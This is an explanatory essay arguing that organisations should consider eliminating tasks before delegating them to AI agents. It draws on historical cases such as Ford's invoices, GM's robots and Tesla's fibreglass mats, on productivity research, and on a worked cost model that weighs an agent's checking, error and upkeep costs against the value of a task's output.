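# Eliminating a task as an alternative to automating it with AI

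## What does it mean to eliminate a task instead of automating it?

Eliminating a task means that neither a person nor a machine does it any longer, while automating it means that a machine does it. An organisation about to hand office work to an AI system can do either, and industrial engineers and management writers have argued since at least the 1940s that organisations should consider elimination first.

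An analyst might spend a day each month producing a sales report, which involves pulling figures from a database, turning them into charts, writing two pages of commentary and emailing the file to forty managers. Producing the report is a *task*, a piece of work with an identifiable output. A check or an approval is also a task. The report belongs to a *process*, a chain of tasks that together produce a result for someone. Here the process might run from recording each sale to deciding how much stock to order. An *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools and access to other systems, could do all of the analyst's work on the report, from the database query to the email. Giving the agent this task is *delegation*, which is automation by an AI agent.

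Now suppose that none of the forty managers opens the file. The agent would produce the report faster and probably for less money, but the report would still be worth nothing. Somebody would also have to maintain the agent's access to the database and verify its numbers. The time and money spent verifying and correcting an agent's output are its *checking cost*. In practice, nobody checks a report that nobody reads, which is a separate problem. If the company stops the report instead, it gets the analyst's day back and has nothing to check.

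The example is invented but plausible. *Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) describes an East Coast insurance company whose regional offices had long sent a series of reports to the home office. The home office filed the reports without ever using them, and nobody in the regional offices knew they went unused.

A report may still matter even if its readers wouldn't miss it. It can go unread for three years and then turn out to be the only record of when a fraud began. Producing such a report is a *protective task*, one whose value lies in preventing or catching a harm, often a rare one. A company that can't tell whether a report is protective might try a *trial removal*, stopping the task for a limited time or in one place to see what it loses. The trial will identify a manager who misses the report within weeks, but it's much less likely to reveal a fraud.

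### Four ways to remove work

The simplest way to eliminate a task is to stop producing its output, as the insurer could have done with its reports. This usually saves more work than the task itself. Mogensen's *Carry Out a Methods Improvement Program*, an article for factory managers, divides every job into "make ready", "do" and "put away", and points out that eliminating a "do" also eliminates the preparation and clean-up around it. For the sales report, these are pulling the data and archiving the report.

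Other tasks exist only because of something that happens earlier in the process, and can be eliminated by removing that cause. *A Supervisor's Guide to Process Charts*, a US government booklet from the 1940s, describes a case editor who reviewed statements while they were still unrevised drafts, and so had to review them again after they left the section chief's desk. The supervisor changed the order of the steps, which eliminated three of them and a bottleneck without requiring anyone to edit faster. Automating the second review would have made it quicker but left its cause in place.

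A third way is to record information once, where it arises, so that nobody has to copy, re-enter or reconcile it later. Hammer described an insurer whose staff, when processing applications, had to enter certain items into separate computer systems as many as five times. Connecting the systems eliminated both the repeated entry and the checking it had made necessary. The idea predates databases. Gilbreth and Gilbreth (1921), in *Process Charts*, reproduced a page of their organisation's rules, printed in 1899, which forbade staff to note workmen's hours in a notebook before filling in the official time sheet, on the grounds that most mistakes in the hours came from copying.

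Finally, some tasks exist because a rule or threshold requires them, and they end when the rule changes. Hammer suggested asking why a manager has to sign a purchase requisition at all, and what would happen if the manager saw only requisitions above $500, or none, but he didn't report what any company had found by asking. The government booklet describes an actual case in which a section chief gave case statements a final review and signature although he had already approved them at an earlier stage. He decided to take a chance and pass the authority to the analyst, which changed four steps and saved hours. The booklet's moral is "Don't pile controls too high; take a calculated risk." That risk deserves more attention than the booklet gives it, because an approval is often a protective task, and the booklet has no figures on the errors that the chief's second review used to catch.

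Which of these applies depends on why the task exists. If managers open the sales report only in bad months, the company could send it only when sales fall by more than a set amount. If the report exists to reconcile sales figures that two departments keep separately, a single shared record would remove the need for it. Either change requires considering the rest of the process. The Gilbreths warned that people who change one step without considering the steps before and after it will often find that the change doesn't suit the whole, so they charted an entire process before altering any part.

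### What does not count as elimination

A fair test of whether a task has been eliminated is whether anyone, anywhere, still does it. Several changes that look like elimination in a company's accounts fail this test.

Eliminating a task is most often confused with cutting staff. A company can dismiss half its analysts and keep every report, or drop the reports and give the analysts something better to do. Official figures from the 1940s mix the two. *Specifications*, a pamphlet promoting the same federal programme as the booklet on process charts, lists among its successes 834 useless forms and records that the Army Service Forces eliminated. It also lists a reduction of 16,298 employees in the Quartermaster Corps within a year. Dropping the forms and records eliminated work, but the pamphlet doesn't break down the staff reduction, which could reflect eliminated work, better methods or more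 work for whoever stayed.

Outsourcing a task doesn't eliminate it either, because another firm's employees now do it and the client pays for it by invoice instead of by salary. The same is true of buying the work from a vendor whose AI agent does it.

Shifting work to customers is harder to judge. Hammer described an electronics equipment manufacturer whose technicians often arrived without the right spare part. The manufacturer began storing parts at each customer's site and set up a telephone line where a diagnostician told customers which part to replace and how, so they could do simple repairs themselves. Hammer counted this as a success, and perhaps the customers did too, since they no longer had to wait for a technician. But the change eliminated only the technician's journey. Customers now did the repairs, and the manufacturer saved money partly because their work was unpaid.

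Most real changes mix elimination with other kinds of change. *Process redesign* means changing which tasks a process contains and who does them, and it may combine elimination with automation. Hammer's example is Mutual Benefit Life, an American insurer where an application for a policy could pass through 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people. This typically took 5 to 25 days, most of which went on passing information from one department to the next. The company gave each application to a single case manager, supported by an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules to a case). Average turnaround fell to between two and five days, and the company cut 100 field office positions. The redesign eliminated the handoffs, but somebody still had to assess the applicant and price the policy. The expert system was automation and the loss of 100 positions was a staff cut, so describing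 the whole change as "work eliminated" would conflate three different things.

### Where the rule comes from

The advice to eliminate before automating has no single author. The best-known early statement of it is probably the management writer Peter Drucker's remark that nothing is more pointless than "doing with great efficiency something that should not be done at all". People misquote Drucker so often that the Drucker Institute keeps a list of real and false quotations, *The Drucker Quote Library*. It lists this remark as genuine but, unlike for several other entries, doesn't name a book, so the attribution looks safe but it's unclear where and when he said it. Drucker also advised executives to log their time, ask what would happen if nobody did each activity, and stop doing it if the answer was "nothing".

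Lillian Gilbreth, the industrial engineer who wrote *Process Charts* with her husband Frank, made almost the same remark about factories. Mogensen quotes her as saying that "entirely too many operations are studied that never should be done at all". Tesla later automated such an operation when it used robots to install unnecessary fibreglass mats. This quotation is also second-hand, and Mogensen doesn't cite a source for it.

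The practical method behind these remarks was called work simplification. Its main tool was the Gilbreths' process chart, on which an observer follows one part or one piece of paper through every operation, movement, inspection and wait. The Gilbreths reported that "exceedingly few" of an organisation's blank forms remain unchanged after charting. But much of what they wanted was better forms, such as ones with a small number in each space to be filled in, so their report is weak evidence of how many forms could have been eliminated.

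During the Second World War the method acquired a fixed order. The US government's Training Within Industry programme advised war plants on training, and the War Manpower Commission's *More Production Through Training* (1943) lists a ten-hour course for supervisors on improving job methods. The course's pocket card, reprinted by the Lean Enterprise Institute, lists the steps. Supervisors write down every detail of a job and question each one, starting with why it is necessary. They then eliminate unnecessary details, combine others where practical, rearrange what is left into a better sequence, and simplify what is needed. The card mentions equipment, such as gravity-fed hoppers and work-holding jigs, only under the last of these steps, simplifying "all necessary details". The Bureau of the Budget's *Supervisor's Guide to the Work Count, Work Distribution Chart, Process Chart* (1945) took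 the method into federal offices, and its booklet on process charts has the same four verbs in the same order.

Mogensen's own version starts with "Can we eliminate?", moves on to combining operations and changing their sequence, place or person, and leaves "Can we improve?" as the last resort. He complained that many attempts at improvement begin with that last question. A firm puts a few key operations on more modern equipment and rearranges the floor a little, he said, but for a slight saving it has only moved its bad methods to a new location. He was thinking of factory machinery, but this is the closest the older sources come to a warning against automating first. He also noticed that people who know an operation intimately, or have done it for years, struggle most to see that it could be eliminated, and he recommended bringing in an outsider who would keep asking why.

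Toyota reached a similar order by way of cost. Toyota's British arm explains *muda*, the Japanese word for waste, as a wide range of activities that add no value, and divides it into seven kinds: transportation, inventory, motion, waiting, over-processing, over-production and defects. An unread report is over-production. Checking the same figure in two departments would be over-processing. Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who developed the company's production system, put the idea as a sum, which Gemba Academy translates from the Japanese:

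current capacity = work done + wasted effort

On this view, a department that removes wasted effort can do more useful work with the people and machines it already has. Toyota (1973), in a handbook used to teach its production system to suppliers, therefore put improving the work before improving the equipment. Suppose a new machine takes over 0.9 of one person's work, and the remaining 0.1 is watching the machine. The company has paid for the machine but still needs the person, so it has saved no wages. Toyota's remedy was a machine that detects a fault and stops itself, which the company still calls *jidoka*, or "autonomation", rather than automation. The handbook's calculation still holds for software, and an AI agent again needs someone to check its work.

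"Adds no value" is a risky test if a manager applies it mechanically, because an inspection doesn't change the product and so looks like waste. Toyota clearly didn't want its suppliers to see inspection that way, since the same handbook asks them to investigate a failure even if it occurs once in a thousand times.

Hammer applied the argument to office computers in 1990, in an article subtitled "Don't Automate, Obliterate". American companies had spent heavily on information technology with disappointing results, he wrote, largely because they used computers to speed up old processes instead of replacing them. He called this "paving the cow paths". He proposed throwing out the old process and designing a new one around what computers made possible, which he named reengineering. The subtitle overstates his hostility to automation, since he wanted companies to use technology "not to automate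 an existing process but to enable a new one". He was also talking about whole processes more than single tasks. *The New Industrial Engineering*, published the same year in MIT Sloan Management Review and based on research in nineteen companies, made a parallel argument. Its notes cite a 1961 Harvard Business School text on work simplification, which is at least one documented link between the wartime factory charts and the office redesigns of the 1990s.

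### Ford's invoices

Hammer's main example is the Ford Motor Company's accounts payable department, which paid suppliers and employed more than 500 people in North America in the early 1980s. Ford's managers planned to streamline the work and install new computer systems, which they expected to cut the head count by about 20%, to around 400. Then they saw that Mazda did the job with 5 people. Even after adjusting for Mazda's smaller size, Ford concluded that its own department was five times as big as it should be. That implies a target of roughly 100 people, too large a cut to achieve by helping the existing clerks work a bit faster.

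In Ford's old process, accounts payable received a copy of each order from purchasing, a copy of the receiving document from the dock when the goods arrived, and an invoice from the supplier. A clerk had to match 14 items of data across the three documents before Ford could pay. The clerks spent most of their time on mismatches, holding up payment while they investigated and generating more paper.

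Ford decided to prevent the mismatches rather than give the clerks better tools for investigating them. Today, an AI agent would be an obvious candidate for that investigative work. The table shows how the change affected each task, as Hammer describes it.

| Task | Old process | New process | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing Ford | The supplier sends an invoice | Ford asks suppliers not to send one | Eliminated |
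| Copying the order to accounts payable | Purchasing sends a copy | Purchasing enters the order once in a shared database | Eliminated |
| Reporting the delivery | The dock sends a copy of its receiving document | A dock clerk checks the goods against the database, then accepts them or sends them back | Changed, with a new decision for the clerk |
| Matching the records | A clerk compares 14 items in three documents | A computer compares 3 items in two records | Reduced, then automated |
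| Investigating mismatches | Clerks spend most of their time on it | The causes of the mismatches are gone | Eliminated |
| Paying the supplier | Accounts payable issues payment | A computer prepares the cheque and accounts payable sends it | Partly automated |

The three remaining items were part number, unit of measure and supplier code. Price wasn't among them, presumably because without an invoice there was no second price to compare with the one in the order.

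Ford used all four ways of removing work. It dropped an output (the invoice), prevented the mismatches that created most of the labour, captured the order once at its source, and changed a rule. The old rule, which Hammer says nobody had ever written down, was "We pay when we receive the invoice." The new one was "We pay when we receive the goods." Ford then automated the small match that was left. If it had automated first, it would have bought software to compare 14 items in three documents, and clerks would still have had to resolve the mismatches.

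However, Ford needed the technology to eliminate the invoice. A dock clerk can't check a delivery against an order without a terminal and a shared database, so Ford could hardly have abolished the invoice first and thought about computers afterwards. "Eliminate before you automate" therefore better describes the order in which to ask the questions than the order in which a company does the work.

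Hammer reports that Ford cut the head count by 75% instead of 20% where it installed the new process, which is close to what the comparison with Mazda implied. The figure needs some care because Hammer had an interest in reengineering looking good. He was president of an information technology consulting firm, and he based the article partly on work with a second consultancy, the Index Group. His main cases are favourable, though he did call reengineering an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result, and many later projects went badly. He doesn't give the number of Ford sites that had the new process, the cost of the system or the rate of wrong payments before and after.

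A head count in one department also doesn't measure how much work disappeared. Receiving clerks had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept a shipment, and purchasing agents became responsible for entering the right address for the cheque. At least one supplier still did all its invoicing work except the mailing. Its accounting system depended on invoices, so it printed them, threw them away, and reconciled Ford's payments against them. The 75% figure is therefore weaker evidence than the mechanism, which doesn't depend on Hammer's word. A company that receives no invoices doesn't need a person or a machine to match them.

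## What happened when firms automated work they had not questioned?

Some firms that automated work before questioning it ended up with expensive machines that saved little labour. The two well-known factory cases are General Motors and Tesla. Tesla built a robot for a task that turned out to make no audible difference to the car. Economists who have studied thousands of firms that bought computers or AI generally find that firms benefit more from the technology when they reorganise around it. It's much harder to tell how much of that benefit comes from dropping tasks.

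### General Motors and NUMMI

General Motors lost $763 million in 1980, and its new chief executive, Roger Smith, decided that it had to automate to compete with Japanese carmakers. In 1982 the company announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan. Armstrong and Shah's *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* describes it as a plan for 4,000 robots. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business case study, puts the wider programme at $40 billion to $45 billion, and spending on new technology and automation at $25 billion for 1983 to 1985 alone.

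GM's finance chief said in 1986 that the company had spent $45 billion since 1980 on its whole automotive business. Assembly Magazine describes a $40 billion capital programme that included new plants across the United States and an expansion in Europe. The case study overstates the cost of automated factories by treating the larger figure as the amount spent on them. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the robots alone.

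GM's robots produced poor results. In 1985, GM's internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage hadn't changed after four years of heavy spending. Some plants ran at half capacity because of faults in their computer systems. Robert Lutz, who held senior jobs at several American carmakers, said that GM had got rid of assembly workers but then needed technicians, who cost more, to look after the machines. GM's share of the American market fell from 48% to 36% during Smith's tenure, although factors unrelated to robots may have contributed.

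GM had meanwhile begun a very different experiment with Toyota. In 1984 their joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), reopened a plant in Fremont, California, that GM had closed two years earlier. GM sold most of the cars, while Toyota designed them and ran the plant. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reports that 85% of NUMMI's workers had worked for GM at Fremont, where absenteeism had reached about 25% and the union had more than 700 grievances outstanding when the plant closed.

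In 1986, John Krafcik, an MIT researcher and former NUMMI quality engineer, compared NUMMI with GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan. The hours in the table are Krafcik's figures, which Adler reprints. The other figures come from *The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990), the best-known account of the research.

| | GM Framingham | NUMMI | Toyota Takaoka |
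|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per car, uncorrected | 40.7 | 20.8 | 18.0 |
| Labour hours per car, corrected | 30.8 | 19.6 | 18.0 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 to 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 days | 2 hours |

The corrections allow for differences in the cars and in the work each plant did, such as the number of welds, the automation of welding and the optional equipment. They shrink the gap between Framingham and NUMMI from about 20 hours to about 11, so nearly half of the raw difference had little to do with how well the plants were run. For the old Fremont plant, Adler prints a corrected total of 48.5 hours, but its two components add up to only 29.1. The uncorrected 1978 figure of 43.1 hours is safer to use, and is still twice NUMMI's.

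Owners reported the defects in a survey by the research firm J.D. Power. According to *The International Assembly Plant Study* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1995), the researchers counted only problems an assembly plant could control, such as water leaks and bad paint, and left out problems with engines and transmissions.

NUMMI used about a third fewer corrected hours than Framingham and had about a third as many defects. Framingham wasn't one of GM's automated showpieces, however. Womack and colleagues chose it as an example of traditional mass production, and later found that it was the worst American-owned plant in their survey. The comparison is therefore better evidence that Toyota's methods worked than that GM's robots failed.

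GM took apart a Pontiac from its new plant in Fairfax, Kansas, and a competing Ford from a plant near Atlanta, then used shop manuals to reconstruct how workers had assembled each car. The GM plant had much more automation but was much less productive. GM attributed 41% of the productivity gap to the design of the cars, because the Ford was easier to build. The Pontiac's front bumper, for example, had 100 parts, compared with ten in the Ford's. GM attributed most of the rest of the gap to how the two plants organised their work.

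That bumper is probably the best evidence on elimination in the GM story. Neither a worker nor a robot has to fit a part that the designers left out. Even if GM had automated the fitting of all 100 parts, its process would still have been more complicated than Ford's.

NUMMI eliminated some work too. Framingham had an enormous area full of finished cars waiting for repairs. Takaoka, the plant NUMMI copied, had almost no repair area, because its workers traced each fault to its cause so that it wouldn't recur. NUMMI also stopped distinguishing between excused and unexcused absences. Managers and workers at the old plant had constantly argued over which absences were excused, and disputes that dragged on became formal grievances. Under the new rule, three absences within 90 days brought a written warning, and a committee considered extenuating circumstances. This was simpler but harsh, and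 the company dismissed more than 80 people for absenteeism in its first years.

Other changes moved work without eliminating it. The old Fremont plant employed 82 industrial engineers. NUMMI had none to define work methods because its production teams wrote and revised the methods themselves.

Adler also considers explanations other than the production system. About 40% of the workers who lost their jobs at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983, so fear may have made those whom NUMMI hired work harder. Toyota's cars were also unusually easy to assemble. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, accepted that the closure had made workers more receptive, but said that many other plants had closed without a similar improvement because their managers carried on as before.

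Automation looks more useful in a larger study than in the GM story. *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (MacDuffie and Krafcik, 1992) divided about sixty car plants by level of automation and by whether they used mass production or *lean production*. Lean production is the Toyota-style system of small stocks, little repair space and skilled teams that solve problems as they arise. The table shows the average for each group.

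| | Mass production | Lean production |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

Automated plants used less labour under both systems. Among mass-production plants the difference was 11 hours, larger than the six-hour difference between mass and lean production in plants with little automation. But very few plants were both lean and less automated. Some of the reduction comes from how the study measures labour, since a robot that takes over a weld removes the welder's hours from the total, and the study doesn't count what the robot cost.

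The plants that combined automation with lean production performed best. MacDuffie and Krafcik observed that the strongest carmakers had reorganised first and automated afterwards, but their data come from a single period, which is not enough to confirm that the order made the difference. They measured stocks, repair space and personnel policies, but didn't record which tasks a plant had dropped.

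### Tesla's fibreglass mats

Tesla repeated GM's mistake on a smaller scale about thirty years later, when it was trying to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. In Tesla's case, the unnecessary task is easy to identify. It was placing fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs and gluing them down, which a robot cell with a vision system did at the company's battery factory in Nevada. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in the *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018) that the robot often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, and that the line kept breaking down. He said the maintenance engineers who kept such a machine running cost far more than people placing the mats by hand would have.

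Tesla tried to improve the process before asking whether it needed the mats. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Reveals His 5-Step Engineering Protocol* quotes Musk as later saying that on the Model 3 he had "automated, accelerated, simplified and then deleted".

Musk asked what the mats were for. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, excerpted in Isegoria's *Step one should be to question the requirements* (2024), the engineering team said the noise reduction team had specified them to cut vibration. The noise reduction team said the engineering team had specified them to reduce the risk of fire. Musk had staff record the sound inside a car with and without the mats. Nobody could hear a difference, so Tesla dropped the mats and no longer needed a robot to place them.

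Musk tells this as a story about a pointless part, but the test covered only noise, one of the two reasons his staff had given him for the mats. The other was fire protection, and neither Isaacson's account nor the earnings call mentions a fire test. Perhaps Tesla did one, or had good reason to think the mats did nothing against fire. The published evidence shows that the mats were useless for noise, but not whether they protected against fire.

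Tesla found other work to remove in the same period. Workers in Nevada put plastic caps on the battery's connecting prongs, and workers at the car factory in California took them off and threw them away. Nobody could name who had asked for the caps, so Musk eliminated them, and according to Isaacson the company never had a problem with bent prongs. Tesla was also making a hole for a front motor in every battery pack, then covering it with a plate in cars that had no front motor. At another station, though, Tesla kept the task and replaced a robot that struggled to grip battery cells with newly hired workers.

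Musk told investors that the time to make a battery pack had fallen from seven hours to under 70 minutes in three weeks. He gave no separate figure for removing the mats, so the whole drop can't be attributed to that change. His complaint was about automating the wrong things, and on the same call he said that the vast majority of Tesla's production was automated and that one fully automated zone was ahead of schedule.

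He later turned the lesson into a procedure. Everyday Astronaut's *Starbase Tour and Interview with Elon Musk* (2021) lists its five steps, which engineers have to follow in this order:

1. Make the requirements "less dumb", whoever they came from.
2. Try very hard to delete the part or process.
3. Simplify and optimise what is left.
4. Speed it up.
5. Automate it.

The rule of thumb for the second step is that engineers who don't have to put back at least 10% of what they delete aren't deleting enough. Musk also wants every requirement to have a person's name on it instead of a department's, since you can ask a person why it exists. Each department had said the other one required the mats.

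The order closely resembles that of the wartime job-methods card, which also put eliminating before improving but had no target for mistakes. Musk doesn't derive his 10% from anything, so it seems to be a judgement. It makes sense where a wrong deletion shows up quickly and is easy to reverse. In the same interview he said that SpaceX, his rocket company, could accept blowing up its Starship prototypes because nobody was on board, but that its Dragon capsule could never fail and needed extreme testing and large margins. A 10% error rate would be reckless for Dragon. His fifth step needs similar care, because it includes removing tests from the production line once most products pass at the end. Those tests are protective tasks, and if they are working, most products should pass at the end.

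Almost all of this comes from Musk. He was speaking to investors in 2018 while Tesla was behind on production, which gave him a reason to present the problem as solved, and Isaacson's version relies heavily on quotations from him. The basic story is still believable, partly because it's unflattering to Musk, who admitted that he had pushed for the automation.

### The productivity paradox

If firms often automate work they should have changed, the disappointing results should appear well beyond a few factories. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had spent heavily on computers for years while measured productivity grew slowly, a pattern economists call the *productivity paradox*. Hammer's explanation was that companies had computerised old processes, and he gave Ford's invoices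 as an example of how to do better.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David offered a parallel from an earlier technology, electricity. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did little for American factory productivity until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but left the factory's layout much as before.

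The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed the shafts and belts, or the people who oiled and repaired them. Owners could also arrange machines to follow the flow of materials instead of lining them up with a shaft, often in a single-storey building that was cheaper to put up. Electrification eliminated these tasks only once factories used the motor differently. As with Ford's shared database, the tasks could not be eliminated until the technology existed.

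David's history also supports a less critical reading of the delay. Owners of steam-powered factories had buildings and equipment with years of use left, so it could be sensible to wait until these wore out. A firm can be slow to reorganise because reorganising is expensive, even if it knows which tasks it would drop.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt later compared growth in computer use with growth in productivity at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much as their cost would suggest. Over five to seven years, they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought the firms had spent the intervening years making changes that made the computers more useful, including organising work in new ways.

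A 2002 study by Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt measured organisation directly by asking large firms whether they used self-managing teams and how much say employees had over the pace and method of their work. Firms that gave employees more say also tended to invest more in computers and skilled staff, and computers contributed more to output in those firms. This is good evidence that technology and organisation work together. But the survey measured who decides how to do the work, so a firm could score highly without having eliminated any tasks.

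Mismeasurement could explain part of the paradox even if managers did nothing wrong. Official statistics are bad at counting convenience, variety and better service, which are much of what computers provide. They also tend to record spending on training and process redesign as a cost, although the benefits can last for years. Measured productivity then looks too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment pays off. American productivity growth sped up in the mid-1990s, which fits this account, the delays David described and Hammer's criticism about equally well.

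### AI in American factories

The most detailed evidence on whether AI follows the same pattern comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with the US Census Bureau. It describes a *J-curve*, in which performance falls at first and then rises.

The main source is a mandatory government survey of manufacturing plants for 2021, usually answered by plant managers. It covered AI use in six functions, including quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, as well as technologies such as machine vision. About 23% of plants used at least some AI. A second dataset follows roughly 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017. Both datasets predate the spread of large language models, so the findings concern systems that predict demand or spot defects, and may not apply to an AI agent that writes reports.

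Comparisons are difficult because plants choose whether to adopt AI. A well-run plant might adopt it early and make AI look better than it is, or a struggling plant might adopt it in desperation and make it look worse. McElheran and colleagues used several methods to deal with this. After adjusting for differences between plants such as size, age and other technology, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. (A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.) They also followed the same firms over time and again found an early loss.

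Another method gave a far larger loss, about 44% in the December 2025 revision. McElheran and colleagues had put it at around 60 percentage points in April. The method uses an *instrument*, something that changes how much AI a plant uses but should have no other effect on its productivity. Here the instrument was whether the plant named a shortage of AI skills as a barrier to adoption.

A 44% loss means a plant that used to make 100 units from given inputs would now make 56. The researchers don't think a typical AI user suffered anything like that. The estimate applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the skills, not to those that would have adopted it anyway. Even for those plants, one might doubt the instrument, because a shortage of AI skills could easily coincide with other weaknesses, or with a manager who knows enough about technology to notice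 the shortage. The change between versions is another reason not to rely on the exact size. The direction of the effect is more certain than either large number, since the simpler methods also showed a loss.

Mismeasurement can't easily explain the whole loss, because plants that used AI also changed in ways the researchers could observe. They held more half-finished goods, which suggests that the steps of production fitted together less well. They also bought more industrial robots and cut staff.

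The later results are better. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% employment growth, in a period when total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5%. These figures cover only surviving businesses, so they leave out any that failed partly because of AI. The data also don't show when each plant adopted AI. The J-curve therefore combines evidence of losses with separate evidence of growth among early adopters, and nobody has tracked a typical plant through both the decline and the recovery.

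Some of the gains may also appear at a firm's other plants. Plants that didn't use AI but belonged to a firm that used it elsewhere had about 40% higher labour productivity, again estimated by the instrument method. If that estimate is even partly right, a loss at one plant can overstate the loss to the whole firm.

The J-curve doesn't show that the plants automated the wrong tasks. A plant would go through much the same dip if every task it gave to AI was worth doing and its staff needed time to learn the new system. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare plants that automated a task with similar plants that dropped it, and this survey had no questions about dropped tasks. Field studies of AI in customer support or software development have found productivity gains, but most of them cover one activity at a time. They can show that a worker answers more queries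 per hour with AI without explaining why customers had to ask.

Older plants suffered most, partly because many of them gave up management practices such as monitoring performance indicators and production targets after adopting AI. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this accounts for roughly half of the productivity loss at older establishments, up from about a third in the April version. They cite earlier research on a car plant where assembly workers noted problems on whiteboards and managers used the notes to improve production. A firm that installs AI to watch the production line might well decide that it no longer needs the whiteboards, and lose information about problems that only the workers had noticed. The study can't show whether managers chose to end these practices or let them lapse in the disruption, but the older plants seem to have automated some work while dropping other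 work that was still useful, so removing work isn't always the safe choice.

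## When is removing a task cheaper than giving it to an AI agent?

Removing a task is cheaper than giving it to an AI agent when the output is worth less than the full cost of having the agent produce it. That cost includes running the agent, checking its work, paying for the errors that get through and maintaining the system. The factory studies didn't record what each task was worth, but a company can at least try to estimate this for its own tasks.

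### The comparison

A hypothetical company's clerks write 10,000 short notes a year, one after every service call, at $12 each and without errors. The company could have an agent write the notes or stop having them written.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| n | Cases a year | 10,000 |
| v | Value of one output to whoever uses it | $2 or $10 |
| c | Agent's cost per case, including checking | $2.00, of which $1.50 is checking |
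| p | Share of cases where an error gets through | 1% |
| L | Average loss per error | $150 |
| F | Yearly cost of building and maintaining the system | $40,000 |
| R | Yearly share of the cost of removal | $10,000 |

An error costs $150 because it sends a technician on a wasted visit. Removing the notes also costs money because someone has to change the forms and software that require a note. *R* is that one-time cost spread over several years.

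Each note from the agent is worth v, costs c to produce and check, and loses pL on average to errors. Multiplying by the number of notes and subtracting the fixed cost gives the yearly result of automating:

n(v − c − pL) − F

Removing the task yields −R, because the company gets no notes and pays only for the change. Removal therefore wins when:

v < c + pL + (F − R)/n

In the example, the right-hand side is $2.00 + $1.50 + $3.00, so the threshold is $6.50. If a note is worth less than that, the company should stop writing notes. The table gives the yearly result of each choice for a note worth $2 and a note worth $10.

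| | v = $2 | v = $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks keep writing the notes | −$100,000 | −$20,000 |
| An agent writes them | −$55,000 | +$25,000 |
| Nobody writes them | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

If each note is worth $2, removing the task would save $90,000 a year against today's cost. Automating it would save only $45,000, though that would still look like a success. If each note is worth $10, automation is the better choice because the notes are worth more than they would cost to produce.

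Replacing the clerks with an agent saves $45,000 in both columns. Both produce the same notes, so the value of a note doesn't affect the comparison. A business case that only compares the agent's cost with current wages will therefore look the same for a useful task and a useless one.

The company pays the same F and R however many notes it needs, so the threshold falls as volume rises. At a million notes a year it is $3.53, and the number of notes may well grow once each one is cheap. In this example, the agent costs less than the clerks only above about 4,700 notes a year. At 1,000 notes the threshold is $33.50, but the choice at that volume is between keeping the clerks and eliminating the notes.

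*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, argues that the overhead of negotiating, specifying and verifying a delegated task can exceed the task's value if it is short and unimportant. The paper recommends doing such tasks directly. That is sensible if a task is worth a little more than the effort of doing it, but if it's worth less, nobody should do it.

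### If agents were free

The price of using AI models is falling, and an obvious objection is that agents are becoming so cheap and capable that it hardly matters whether a task is useful. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists its newest model at $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. At the new prices, the 50 cents the invented company pays its agent's provider per note would buy about 25,000 tokens of reading and 7,500 of writing, which is generous for a short note.

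Even if the agent cost nothing to run, the threshold would fall only from $6.50 to $6.00, because the company would still pay for checking, errors and upkeep. The $2 note would still be worth removing.

A more reliable agent would change the answer much more than a cheaper one. If errors fell to 0.1% without any checking, the threshold would be $3.65, of which $3.00 is upkeep minus the cost of removal. If upkeep then fell to $10,000 a year, the threshold would be 65 cents, and the company should automate even the $2 note. If upkeep fell further, the threshold could drop below zero, and leaving a useless task running would then cost less than removing it. So the objection could turn out to be right, but mainly because of fewer errors and lower upkeep rather than cheaper tokens.

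It's less clear how a company would know that it can stop checking. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the checker is more likely to find an error the longer they look. In its example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but leads to a loss of 600 minutes if it goes undetected. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain an error.

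When the agent's error rate is above 0.85%, a checker who knows how often it errs and checks just enough will leave errors in 0.85% of the finished drafts, however good the agent is. A better agent therefore saves checking time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate. Cutting the error rate to a tenth saves about 11.5 minutes a draft, whether it falls from 50% to 5% or from 10% to 1%. Below 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, and the finished work improves as the agent does. To be 95% confident that an agent is that good, a company would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

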